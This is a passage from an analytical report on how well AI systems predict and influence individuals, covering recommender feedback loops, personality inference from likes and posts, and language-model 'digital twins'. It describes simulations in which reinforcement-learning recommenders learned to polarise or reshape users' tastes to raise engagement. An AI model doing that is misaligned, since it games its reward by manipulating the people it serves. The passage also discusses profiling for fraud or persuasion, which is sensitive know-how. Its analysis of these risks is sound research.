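Suppose a platform promotes a series more prominently the more likely it thinks a user is to watch it. Without promotion, the user would watch with a probability of 20 percent, and every 10 points in the forecast add 5 points to the real probability. The first model, trained before any promotion, forecasts 20 percent, and the resulting promotion raises the real probability to 30 percent. A retrained model forecasts 30 percent, which raises the probability to 35 percent, and with further retraining both numbers settle at 40 percent. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but promotion accounts for half of the 40 percent. If every 10 points in the forecast added more than 10 points to the probability, retraining would keep raising the forecast until it reached a limit.

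The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so makes itself wrong. Some forecasts do prevent what they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam. Later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, and efficient to compute, however the predictions affect the outcome. But it also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. In the example, a forecast of 40 percent is accurate whether or not the user is glad to have watched the series.

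Accuracy measured on a live platform is therefore ambiguous evidence of how well a model can predict choices it does not influence. Netflix's background test gives clearer evidence because the new model's forecasts could not affect what users did, though the existing system still determined what they saw.

### Systems that gain by changing what users want

A recommender can reduce its performative risk by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. The incentive to do the second is stronger when developers train a system to maximise engagement over a long period, because an early recommendation that changes someone's tastes can increase their engagement later. Developers do this training with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward.

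Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The users' tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices less random and so easier to serve. A recommender that aimed only for immediate engagement reached a total engagement of 5.71. Another, trained for long-term engagement, reached 7.49 but moved users much further from their original tastes. Judged by those original tastes, the items users chose scored 1.99 with the first recommender and −0.08 with the second. The researchers then added a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the chosen items scored 6.21 by the original tastes.

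Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on the simulated users' past choices to forecast how their tastes would change under a recommender they had not yet used. The model did nearly as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. This kind of forecasting is close to response prediction, but it covers a series of recommendations instead of a single message.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender system for political news. Five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more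 likely to click on their own side's articles later. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly opposing articles, which got few clicks but polarised the user, and spent the second half showing articles from the side the user now favoured more strongly. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because no article would have changed that user's tastes.

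The manipulation earned the program very little extra reward. A crude rule earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for ten rounds and then recommending only the most successful one. Yet repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. A company that measured only engagement might never notice which strategy its system had adopted.

In both simulations, the researchers built in the effect that the programs exploited. The results show that a program can find and use a way to change people's tastes if one exists, but not how changeable real people are or whether commercial systems change their tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans say we can learn less from their study about how tampering would appear in a real setting. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often harmful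 shifts happen in practice.

The evidence on real users is less direct. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences, including a 2014 study of mood and a 2013 study of whether recommendations pull consumers' preferences towards them. These experiments make the simulated mechanism more plausible, but they don't show that a system has learned to produce such effects for its own reward. The live tests at Kuaishou don't establish this either, since people may spend longer in an app because it suits their existing tastes better.

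### Facebook's "loyalty prediction"

The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (April 2018) described a confidential Facebook document about a service called "loyalty prediction". Facebook would search its more than 2 billion users for people "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor, and could identify millions of them. A company could then advertise to these people before they had decided to switch. The document mentioned data on location, devices, Wi-Fi networks, video viewing, interests and friendships, including how similar users were to their friends. According to the document, Facebook aggregated and anonymised the data.

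The law professor Frank Pasquale told The Intercept that such predictions could become self-fulfilling, because a company that makes one has a financial interest in it coming true. Facebook replied that it had been open about using machine learning for advertisements, but denied using FBLearner Flow, the internal software that the article linked to the service, for marketing. It did not answer questions about which data it used for behavioural predictions or whether it might use those predictions in politics. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that Facebook, like many other platforms, used machine learning "to show the right ad to the right person", but that it did not claim to know what people think or feel and did not give advertisers individuals' personal information.

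The reporting shows what Facebook offered advertisers but gives no figures for how well it worked. A list of customers predicted to leave could save an advertiser money even if most of them were going to stay.

The advertiser would also struggle to check the forecast. When a customer on the list sees the advertisement and stays, either the advertisement worked or the customer was never going to leave. To tell the two apart, Facebook would have to withhold the advertisement from a random part of the list.

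### Choices without a history

Recommenders predict most accurately when the same person has made many similar choices and many other people have faced the same options. Koren and colleagues call the opposite case the cold start problem, in which a system that relies only on past ratings has no ratings to use for a new user or a new film. Many decisions a manipulator would want to predict are closer to a cold start. An official may be offered a bribe once in a career, and records of what the official watches or buys may be of little help in predicting whether the official will take it.

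Netflix partly addresses this problem by giving the model a description of each new title, drawn from its text, its links to other titles and notes by human editors. In the background test, Xu and colleagues found the largest improvement, 28.1 percent, on titles the model had no learned identity for. A language model could similarly use a written description of an unfamiliar decision alongside a person's records. But choosing a new film is a familiar kind of decision for someone who has watched hundreds, so the Netflix test gives no evidence about kinds of decisions the person has never faced.

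## Predicting personality from digital traces, and choices from personality

A forecaster who wants to know whether an official will take a first bribe has no earlier bribes to go on. The forecaster can instead use whatever records exist to estimate a lasting trait, such as how anxious or dutiful the official is, and then predict from that trait whether they will take the bribe, but both steps lose information.

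### How a questionnaire measures personality

Most research on the first step uses the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists found by studying which words describing personality tend to go together. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a 2020 study, lists them as openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to feel bad easily, and the other names mean roughly what they do in ordinary speech. Each trait is a scale, and most people fall in the middle.

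The questionnaire that Di Cursi and colleagues gave to language models has 60 statements, 12 for each trait. People rate each one from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Suppose a man gives a 4 to a statement that he is outgoing and a 2 to a statement that he tends to be quiet. Agreeing with the second statement would indicate low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts his answer from 6 to get 4. His extraversion score is the average of his answers to the 12 extraversion statements, after reversing those like the second. Among the 125 Facebook users in the study, the median extraversion score was 3.40 and the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread, was 0.85.

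Studies of trait prediction usually treat these self-ratings as the truth. If a man wrongly believes he is easy-going, he will get a high score for agreeableness, and the study will count a model's more accurate, lower estimate as an error.

### From page likes to trait scores

The classic method predicts people's traits from the Facebook pages they publicly "liked", such as pages about bands, brands and jokes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken psychological tests through a Facebook app and shared their likes.

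The researchers began with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell contained 1 if the person liked the page and 0 otherwise. People had 170 likes on average, so about 99.7 percent of the cells were zeros.

They then used singular-value decomposition, a close relative of the matrix factorisation used in film recommenders, to reduce the table's 55,814 columns to 100 components. Each component is a weighted mixture of pages that tend to attract the same people. Without this step, the table would have had almost as many columns as people, and a model could have fitted accidents of the sample instead of real patterns.

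Next came a linear regression, which finds the weights that best turn the components into a trait score:

trait score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a person's values on the components, and α and the βs are the same for everyone. With two components and invented weights, the formula for extraversion might be 3.4 + 0.3C₁ − 0.2C₂. Someone with values of 1 and 0.5 would get 3.4 + 0.3 − 0.1, or 3.6.

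The researchers tested the formula by dividing the volunteers into ten groups, fitting the weights on nine and predicting the scores of the tenth, then repeating this until they had predicted every group's scores. The predictions correlated with the volunteers' questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, and less strongly for the other three traits.

Kosinski and colleagues concluded that someone's likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test itself, because 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores on two occasions. But 0.50 is low for a test-retest correlation, and the questionnaire had only 20 questions for all five traits. If half the variation in scores is noise, a perfect measure of lasting openness would correlate with them at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50), so the predictions from likes fell further short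 of the best possible result than the comparison with 0.50 suggests. For the other traits, the predictions' correlations with questionnaire scores were only about half the test-retest correlations.

The study's figures for yes-or-no attributes look much better, including 88 percent for telling gay men from heterosexual men and 85 percent for telling Democrats from Republicans. Each figure is the chance of ranking two people correctly when one comes from each group. In the sample, 4.3 percent of the men counted as gay, so calling every man heterosexual would have been right 95.7 percent of the time. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, then among the 4.3 percent of men scored as most likely to be gay, about 60 percent would be heterosexual.

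Few of the likes that helped predict a trait were obviously related to it. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking a page about curly fries. People therefore can't easily hide a trait by avoiding pages that seem to give it away. Predictions based on even a single like were somewhat better than chance, though each further like improved them less.

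Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a computer's judgments of personality with those of people's friends, using a sample of 86,220 volunteers who had answered 100 questions about themselves. The computer's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends' judgments (quoted in Bownds, 2015). The Stanford Daily article *Researchers find computers are better predictors of personality than friends, family* lists how many likes the computer needed to outperform each kind of acquaintance.

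| Judge | Likes the computer needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Family member | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

Many people had too few likes for the computer to beat everyone on this list, since the median in the 2013 study was 68. The friends and relatives could record what they knew only on a ten-question form, so the comparison probably understates how well they knew the volunteers. The computer had also learned from other people's self-ratings which likes go with a high score, while the friends and relatives had no such training.

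Written text has been less informative than likes in some of this research, at least when researchers analysed it by counting words. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of studies covering more than 85,000 people, which tested whether their use of certain categories of words, such as pronouns and emotional language, correlated with their Big Five scores. On average, the categories explained about 5 percent of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22.

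### Language models need only a text and a question

The regression needed thousands of people who had both shared their likes and answered a questionnaire, and a researcher who wanted to predict a new trait had to collect new scores. A language model can estimate a trait without this data collection. A user pastes a person's posts into the prompt and asks the model to rate the trait, or to answer the questionnaire as that person would. Ye and colleagues cite Peters and Matz (2024) and Wright and colleagues (2026) among recent studies that use language models to infer people's dispositions from material such as social media posts, essays and clinical narratives.

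In their own comparison, Ye and colleagues gave general-purpose models a person's records together with the name and definition of a trait. Asking about a different trait only requires changing the definition, so a fraudster no longer needs a training dataset to assess how trusting a particular person is.

The method is easier, but the estimates aren't clearly more accurate. Three leading models' Big Five estimates had average correlations of 0.23 to 0.26 with Reddit users' self-ratings. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a 2016 review, reports that Kosinski and colleagues had reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 using likes. The comparison is rough because the people, the questionnaires and the kind of data all differed.

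Di Cursi and colleagues looked more closely at whether a model uses what a person has written. They took Facebook users with at least 25 posts and had GPT-4 and three small open models answer the 60 statements, sometimes all in one prompt and sometimes one at a time. They repeated the test without the posts. When GPT-4 answered one statement at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50 points on the five-point scale with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two of the small models had an average error of 0.47 without the posts.

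The study's main baseline was a score drawn at random from the distribution in a large survey, and its error for openness was 0.68. This baseline is easy to beat because, if scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would reduce the error by about 30 percent, to about 0.48.

GPT-4's overall error was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most users rated themselves as very open, so a model that tends to predict high scores will look accurate on average. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce the error, and sometimes increased it.

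Newer models than GPT-4 also keep their estimates close together. On the Reddit data, the estimates of the three leading models that Ye and colleagues tested were only about 40 percent as widely spread as people's own scores. Some narrowing is correct when the evidence is weak, although the researchers treat the narrowing they found as a bias. If a model's estimates correlate with the true scores at 0.25, it minimises its squared error by spreading them a quarter as widely as the scores. The low correlation would hinder a fraudster who only wants a list of the most trusting people, but the narrowing wouldn't, because it leaves people in the same order.

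*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2026) reports a much more impressive figure for a different task. The researchers gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked them to fill in nine other psychological questionnaires as those people would. The correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers closely matched those in the human data (R² above 0.88, where 1 is perfect). A model can do well on this measure if it captures which traits usually go together, even when it is often wrong about a particular person.

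### What Chiron adds

Chiron, the fine-tuned model built by Ye and colleagues, brings back the labelled training data. Its developers trained it partly on writing by people who had also rated themselves, and partly on questionnaires and invented first-person stories. Chiron also doesn't write its rating as text. It reads a person's records and represents them internally as a long vector, from which the developers subtract the average vector for everyone. A trait score then depends on how closely the remainder points in a direction learned for that trait:

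score = a × cosine of the angle between the person's vector and the trait's direction + b

The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training fits a separate a and b for each trait. The developers can use this method to score 109 traits, feelings and values at once.

Chiron's correlation with people's self-ratings averaged 0.39 across five datasets and two rather different tasks, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the three general-purpose models. The highest correlation, 0.64, was for anxiety in texts that people wrote about their worries during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the general-purpose models did about as well (0.60 to 0.64). People may simply have stated in these texts how anxious they were. For the Big Five, Chiron averaged 0.28, and all three general-purpose models did slightly better than Chiron on agreeableness.

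A passing mood may be more useful to a manipulator than a lasting trait. To send a letter with a false deadline when the woman is worried, the lender needs to know how she feels that night. Her latest messages might reveal this far more clearly than a year of posts reveals her personality.

### How far off the estimate is for one person

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the estimates account for. A correlation of 0.40 therefore accounts for 16 percent, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains. The error that remains for one person is

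typical error = standard deviation of the trait × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. The next table applies this formula to a trait with a standard deviation of 0.85, like extraversion among the Facebook users. The last column shows how often the estimate would correctly place someone in the upper or lower half of the population, assuming that both scores and estimates follow bell curves. It comes from the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The correlations come from different people and questionnaires, so the table isn't a ranking of methods.

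| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Variation explained | Typical error in points | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0 | 0% | 0.85 | 50% |
| Word categories, meta-analysis | 0.22 | 5% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Chiron, Big Five | 0.28 | 8% | 0.82 | 59% |
| Chiron, all five datasets | 0.39 | 15% | 0.78 | 63% |
| Friends, 2015 | 0.49 | 24% | 0.74 | 66% |
| Facebook likes, 2015 | 0.56 | 31% | 0.70 | 69% |

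If a forecaster knows nothing about a man, the best estimate of his extraversion is the average, 3.4, and there is a 95 percent chance that his real score lies between about 1.7 and the top of the scale. If a model whose predictions correlate with real scores at 0.39 then uses his posts to place him higher than about 84 percent of people, the best estimate rises to 3.7, but the range still runs from 2.2 to the top of the scale. He is probably more outgoing than most people, but he could easily be quieter than average.

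Chiron's Big Five estimates were off by an average of 23 to 27 percentile points, depending on the trait. If people's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 for everybody is off by an average of 25 points. Chiron's estimates rank people better than chance, but as estimates of one person's score they are, on average, hardly more accurate than guessing 50.

### From a trait to a choice

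Suppose a lender estimates from clients' posts how prone to worry each of them is, and the estimates correlate with the clients' real scores at 0.40. Suppose also that a client's inclination to accept a loan correlates at 0.20 with being prone to worry. This second number is invented, but Ye and colleagues note that trait profiles often predict specific choices only weakly. If the posts carry no information about borrowing except what they reveal about worry, the two correlations multiply:

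correlation between estimate and choice = 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08

The estimate then accounts for 0.64 percent of the variation in people's inclination to borrow. If half the clients would accept the loan, a forecast based on the posts would be right for between 52 and 53 clients in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Even a lender who knew every client's exact trait score would be right for only about 56.

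The forecast is slightly more useful for choosing whom to contact. Among the 10 percent of clients with the highest estimates, about 56 percent would accept.

Using all five traits improves the forecast only slightly. If the traits were unrelated to one another and each had the same two correlations, the combined forecast would correlate with the choice at 0.18 and be correct about 56 percent of the time. This estimate is generous, since few choices are likely to depend on all five traits equally.

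The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the posts reveal nothing about the choice beyond what they reveal about personality. If a client writes that her rent is overdue, the lender learns something about her need for a loan that her personality score would not show. Without the assumption, correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 are mathematically compatible with a correlation of up to 0.98 between posts and choice.

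Some evidence suggests that likes contain extra information of this kind. Youyou and colleagues tested outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and found that computer estimates of personality predicted some of them better than people's own questionnaire scores did. An estimate that reflected only the trait, with some error, would be unlikely to do better than the questionnaire unless the questionnaire was very noisy. More likely, some likes are directly connected with the outcome, as when a person likes pages about a political party. A forecaster may therefore predict a choice better by skipping the personality score and using the records directly.

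Ye and colleagues also tested whether Chiron's trait scores and its predicted answers change together. They wrote records for a hypothetical person and replaced three disorganised habits, one at a time, with orderly ones. Chiron's estimate of the person's conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. Because the person was hypothetical, the experiment shows how Chiron connects traits with preferences but not whether the connection is that strong in real people. If real people's orderliness is only weakly related to their taste in jobs, a rise of two points after three changed habits is far too large.

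A trait score might also help someone choose which message to show a person. Kosinski and colleagues suggested in 2013 that insurance advertisements might stress security to neurotic users, but only a trial that varied the advertisements could show whether that works.

### Cambridge Analytica and Thorsten-4

Companies have made much larger claims. In 2016 Alexander Nix, the head of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, said it had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The company had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. After this became a scandal in 2018, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated. In its final letter to Parliament in 2020, the regulator said the company had mostly used well-known techniques. It thought the predictions were probably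 much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and it found that some of the company's staff had doubted them.

On November 12, 2026, the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Businesses can give it interview transcripts, emails or calls. It then assesses 50 traits and simulates how a person might respond in different situations. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the company reports 90 percent predictive accuracy and says it checked the model's output against established psychological assessments and what participants did afterwards.

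The 90 percent figure means little without knowing what the model predicted. If the task was to say whether people fall in the upper or lower half on some trait, 90 percent accuracy would require a correlation of about 0.95, and the highest correlation in the table above is 0.56. If the task was to predict something that nine in ten people do, predicting that everyone does it would be right 90 percent of the time. Either test would also need to be run on people whose data the developers had not used to build the model.

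The evidence millionways has described is mostly about effort and commercial interest. The company says that its research involved more than 7,000 participants, that psychologists annotated more than 35 million words, and that several executive search firms compared the model's readings with their own assessments. But agreement with a recruiter doesn't show how a candidate will behave once hired. The company's most concrete result is a 37 percent return, before trading costs, in tests of trading signals based on earnings calls and other corporate communications. An unnamed hedge fund has been trading a $50 million portfolio with the product since the second quarter of 2026, but the launch announcement didn't include the fund's returns.

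## Language models that answer as a particular person

A forecaster can give a language model a person's own records and have it predict the person's choice directly, without using a personality score. A model used this way is called a digital twin. Most researchers build twins from interviews and questionnaires, because people who have already answered hundreds of questions can answer a few more to check the predictions.

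### How to build a twin

Park and colleagues use a simple method to simulate individuals. They instruct a language model to simulate a specific real survey respondent, then give it the person's records and up to four survey questions with answer options. The model must return one option for each question. For example, one participant had told the interviewer, "I've been on disability for about 17 years." Given the interview transcript and a question about whether the participant has a supervisor at work, the model should pick "no". The researchers then compare its pick with the participant's own answer, which the model never sees.

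Putting the whole record in the prompt is the simplest method, but records can be long, so some researchers have a model write a summary first. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) compared the two methods using a large German household survey. Summaries cut the average prompt from about 7,100 words to 2,800, but they lost detail. One woman had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but her summary said only that she does not get annoyed. When the three small models in the study had all of a person's data, they were more accurate with the original answers than with a summary, by up to 9.8 percentage points.

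Other summaries have done better. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted each person's answers into a profile covering their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. In a test on 100 people, two small OpenAI models were about 1.2 points more accurate with this profile than with the raw answers. When Park and colleagues replaced their interview transcripts with bullet points, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Whether a summary helps seems to depend on how it is written and which model uses it.

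Retrieval is another way to shorten the prompt. A program searches the person's records for the passages most relevant to the question and gives the model only those. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that chooses which of a person's survey answers to use for each prediction, so that a researcher can see which answers the prediction is based on. Retrieval can miss relevant passages, though. A search for passages about supervisors might not find the remark about disability, even though that remark settles the question about a supervisor.

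A developer can also fine-tune the model on other people's records and answers, as Chiron's developers did. The model can then learn which answers tend to go with which kinds of record, and use this to predict the answers of someone who was not in the training data.

### Two hours of conversation

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, following a script that other researchers had written for a study of American life and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then filled in several questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and did so again two weeks later. In the November 2026 version of the study, the twins run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and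 predict answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| What the forecaster uses | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's short description of themselves | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
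| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics is hardly better than guessing the most common answer, even though the demographics include ideology and party and many of the questions are political. The interview and surveys together give a personalisation gain of 12.4 points over demographics. This closes about 65 percent of the gap between the demographic twins and test-retest agreement, and fine-tuning raises that to 77 percent.

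Twins given the interview and surveys also gave less generic answers than the demographic twins. Park and colleagues compared both with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins matched the generic answer 75 percent of the time and the real person's answer 61 percent of the time. With the interview and surveys, the twins matched the generic answer 64 percent of the time and the person's answer 73 percent of the time.

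Some of this gain comes from finding answers in the transcript rather than predicting them. Park and colleagues estimate that a typical transcript states the answer to about 10 percent of the questions and implies the answer to another 31 percent. On the remaining questions, the interview twins were still about 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so roughly 25 minutes of conversation was enough for three-quarters of the gain.

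The twins estimated personality better than the models that worked from social media posts. Guessing the average for everyone gave an error of 0.65 points on the five-point trait scales, and so did predicting from demographics. Using the interview and surveys reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people's own answers two weeks later. However, the same records did not improve predictions of choices in games played for money.

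Three of the researchers have a commercial interest in the method because they co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026.

### Where the "85 percent" came from

The first version of the study, in 2024, became known for the claim that twins could replicate people's answers with 85 percent accuracy. That figure is relative accuracy (accuracy divided by test-retest agreement). Participants repeated about 81 percent of their answers on the full set of 177 questions, so the twins were right about 69 percent of the time. On the current set of 150 questions, always giving the most common answer achieves a relative accuracy of 75 percent.

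The current 69.4 percent for interviews is similar to the original result because a newer model has roughly made up for a harder test. Peng and colleagues had objected that outsiders couldn't tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since compared every interview question with every survey question and removed 27 survey questions that nearly matched interview questions, such as whether the person owns or rents their home. Including them would raise the new interview twins' accuracy to 72.4 percent. The original twins ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a check on 100 participants, GPT-4o twins built from interviews were right 64.0 percent of the time, a relative accuracy of 81 percent.

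### The Columbia study

Researchers at Columbia University got a much less encouraging result, despite asking each person even more questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions over four sessions, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and what people would pay for various products. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

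Each person's twin answered the same new questions with the person's earlier answers in its prompt. Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which could easily be chance. They did help the twins rank people, but even a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people. (A model that knew nothing about anyone reached 0.080, perhaps because people in different experimental groups saw different material and their twins saw the same material.)

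### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. The 2024 paper reported correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues reported the more demanding correlations across people. But Park and colleagues now report correlations between twins and participants on questions with ordered answers that are still far higher than Columbia's, at 0.64 for the twins with interviews and surveys and 0.51 for the older GPT-4o twins with interviews. Their method estimates the correlation between the opinions behind the answers, which tends to give a higher figure than correlating the answers themselves, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

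The model probably matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model the Columbia researchers could have used in 2025. But GPT-4o, an older model, had already gained about 8 points from the interviews in Park and colleagues' study.

The biggest difference is probably what the twins had to predict. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions, and the interviews and other survey answers include many of the same topics. To test how much this overlap helps, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o twins a person's other survey answers, with and without those from the same block of the survey as the question. Accuracy was 64.3 percent with the related answers and 60.2 percent without them, compared with 56.2 percent for demographics. About half of the gain over demographics came from closely related questions. Columbia's participants, by contrast,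 reacted to articles, job advertisements and other material that their records didn't cover.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's German study supports this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from answers to up to 766 questions, then tested them on 183 other questions. Their twins did far better than Columbia's, although the measures were similar and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. One model scored about 0.65 with no personal data, 0.706 with demographics and 0.762 with the full record. Its correlation across people rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with the full record. The best correlation for any model was 0.590, three times Columbia's.

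Kinzinger and Hartmann's explanation is that each question in the German survey reveals more about a person than the personality and reasoning questions in the Columbia dataset. That may be right, but their test was also easier in one respect. They picked the test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the records, so even after they removed near-duplicates, most test questions were probably closely related to answers in the prompt. More than half of the test questions concerned migration, housing or work, and fewer than 4 percent concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's answers about their rent and landlord help predict their other answers about housing, but may not help much in predicting which articles they would share.

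The German result still matters for misuse because Kinzinger and Hartmann chose this survey for its resemblance to the customer records that companies already hold. A twin may work well for a firm that wants to fill in missing facts about a customer, but a fraudster who wants to predict the customer's reaction to an unfamiliar story faces a task closer to the one the Columbia researchers studied.

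### New topics and changed minds

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model answering as a particular person can predict how that person's opinion would change. They had a chatbot interview people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules, and kept data from 54 participants. The model had to infer a person's beliefs from the interview, such as whether they think more reliable technology would raise or lower support for surveillance cameras. It also had to predict how the person would respond to a new condition. For example, participants learned that footage would be kept for only two days and checked only after a problem, then rated the effect on their opinion from 1 to 10 and said how much reasons such as privacy mattered to them.

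| | Inferring a belief | Predicting the response to a new condition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, with the interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, with the same person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |

The participants' figures come from only 13 people, so they are rough. The scoring of responses to new conditions is also lenient, because an answer counts as correct if it is within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. If people's answers were spread evenly, always guessing the middle of the scale would be correct 50 to 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored slightly above that with the interview on the right topic and below it with an interview on another topic.

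Giving the model more of the interview seemed to improve its inferences about beliefs by about 5 points, though the sample was too small to be sure. It made almost no difference to predictions of how people would respond to new conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match a question to similar remarks on the same topic, and do not learn how the person thinks in a way that carries over to other topics. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to change a person's mind, since they need to predict the response to something the person hasn't heard yet. But models newer than GPT-4o may do better, and rating a hypothetical policy is quite different from making a real decision.

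### Accuracy about people and accuracy about populations

A set of digital twins can match a population's overall answers even when each twin predicts its own person poorly. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A, the rest choose B, and a model has no information about which people choose which. If it answers A for everyone, it is right 70 percent of the time, but nobody in its simulated population chooses B. If it answers A for a random 70 percent and B for the rest, its simulated population has the correct split, but it is right for only about 58 percent of individuals.

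In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models on how accurately they predicted the answers of individuals and of populations. (Another benchmark with the same name uses records of trades.) The tasks draw on economic games and a 50-question personality test taken by people around the world. For populations, they measured how far the spread of a model's answers was from the spread of people's. Claude Opus 5 ranked first for individuals and third for populations, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second for individuals and first for populations. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second for populations but eighteenth for individuals. Its answers were nearly as varied as people's, whereas the best general-purpose models showed only about 50 to 70 percent of the human variation.

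An evaluation of dangerous capabilities should use the individual scores, because a blackmailer would want the model that most accurately predicts the target's choices. A company forecasting sales of a new product could still reasonably prefer Centaur.

Those scores depended heavily on how closely the record resembled the question. Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted a person's answer to a personality question 30.7 percent of the time from demographics, and 49.0 percent of the time when given the person's answers to all the other questions. In the games, its predictions of a player's next move were off by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale when given earlier rounds of the same game, and by 25.8 points when given only the player's moves in other games. The two game tasks use different sets of games, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern when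 they switched topics.

### Whether newer models and fine-tuning are closing the gap

Newer models have made twins more accurate, but they have improved predictions from demographics almost as much. The table compares the two models that Park and colleagues used. The GPT-4o figures for interviews come from the check on 100 participants, and the prompts for the two models also differed.

| Model | Demographics | Interview | Interview and surveys | Personalisation gain |
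|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 64.0% | 66.8% | 10.6 points |
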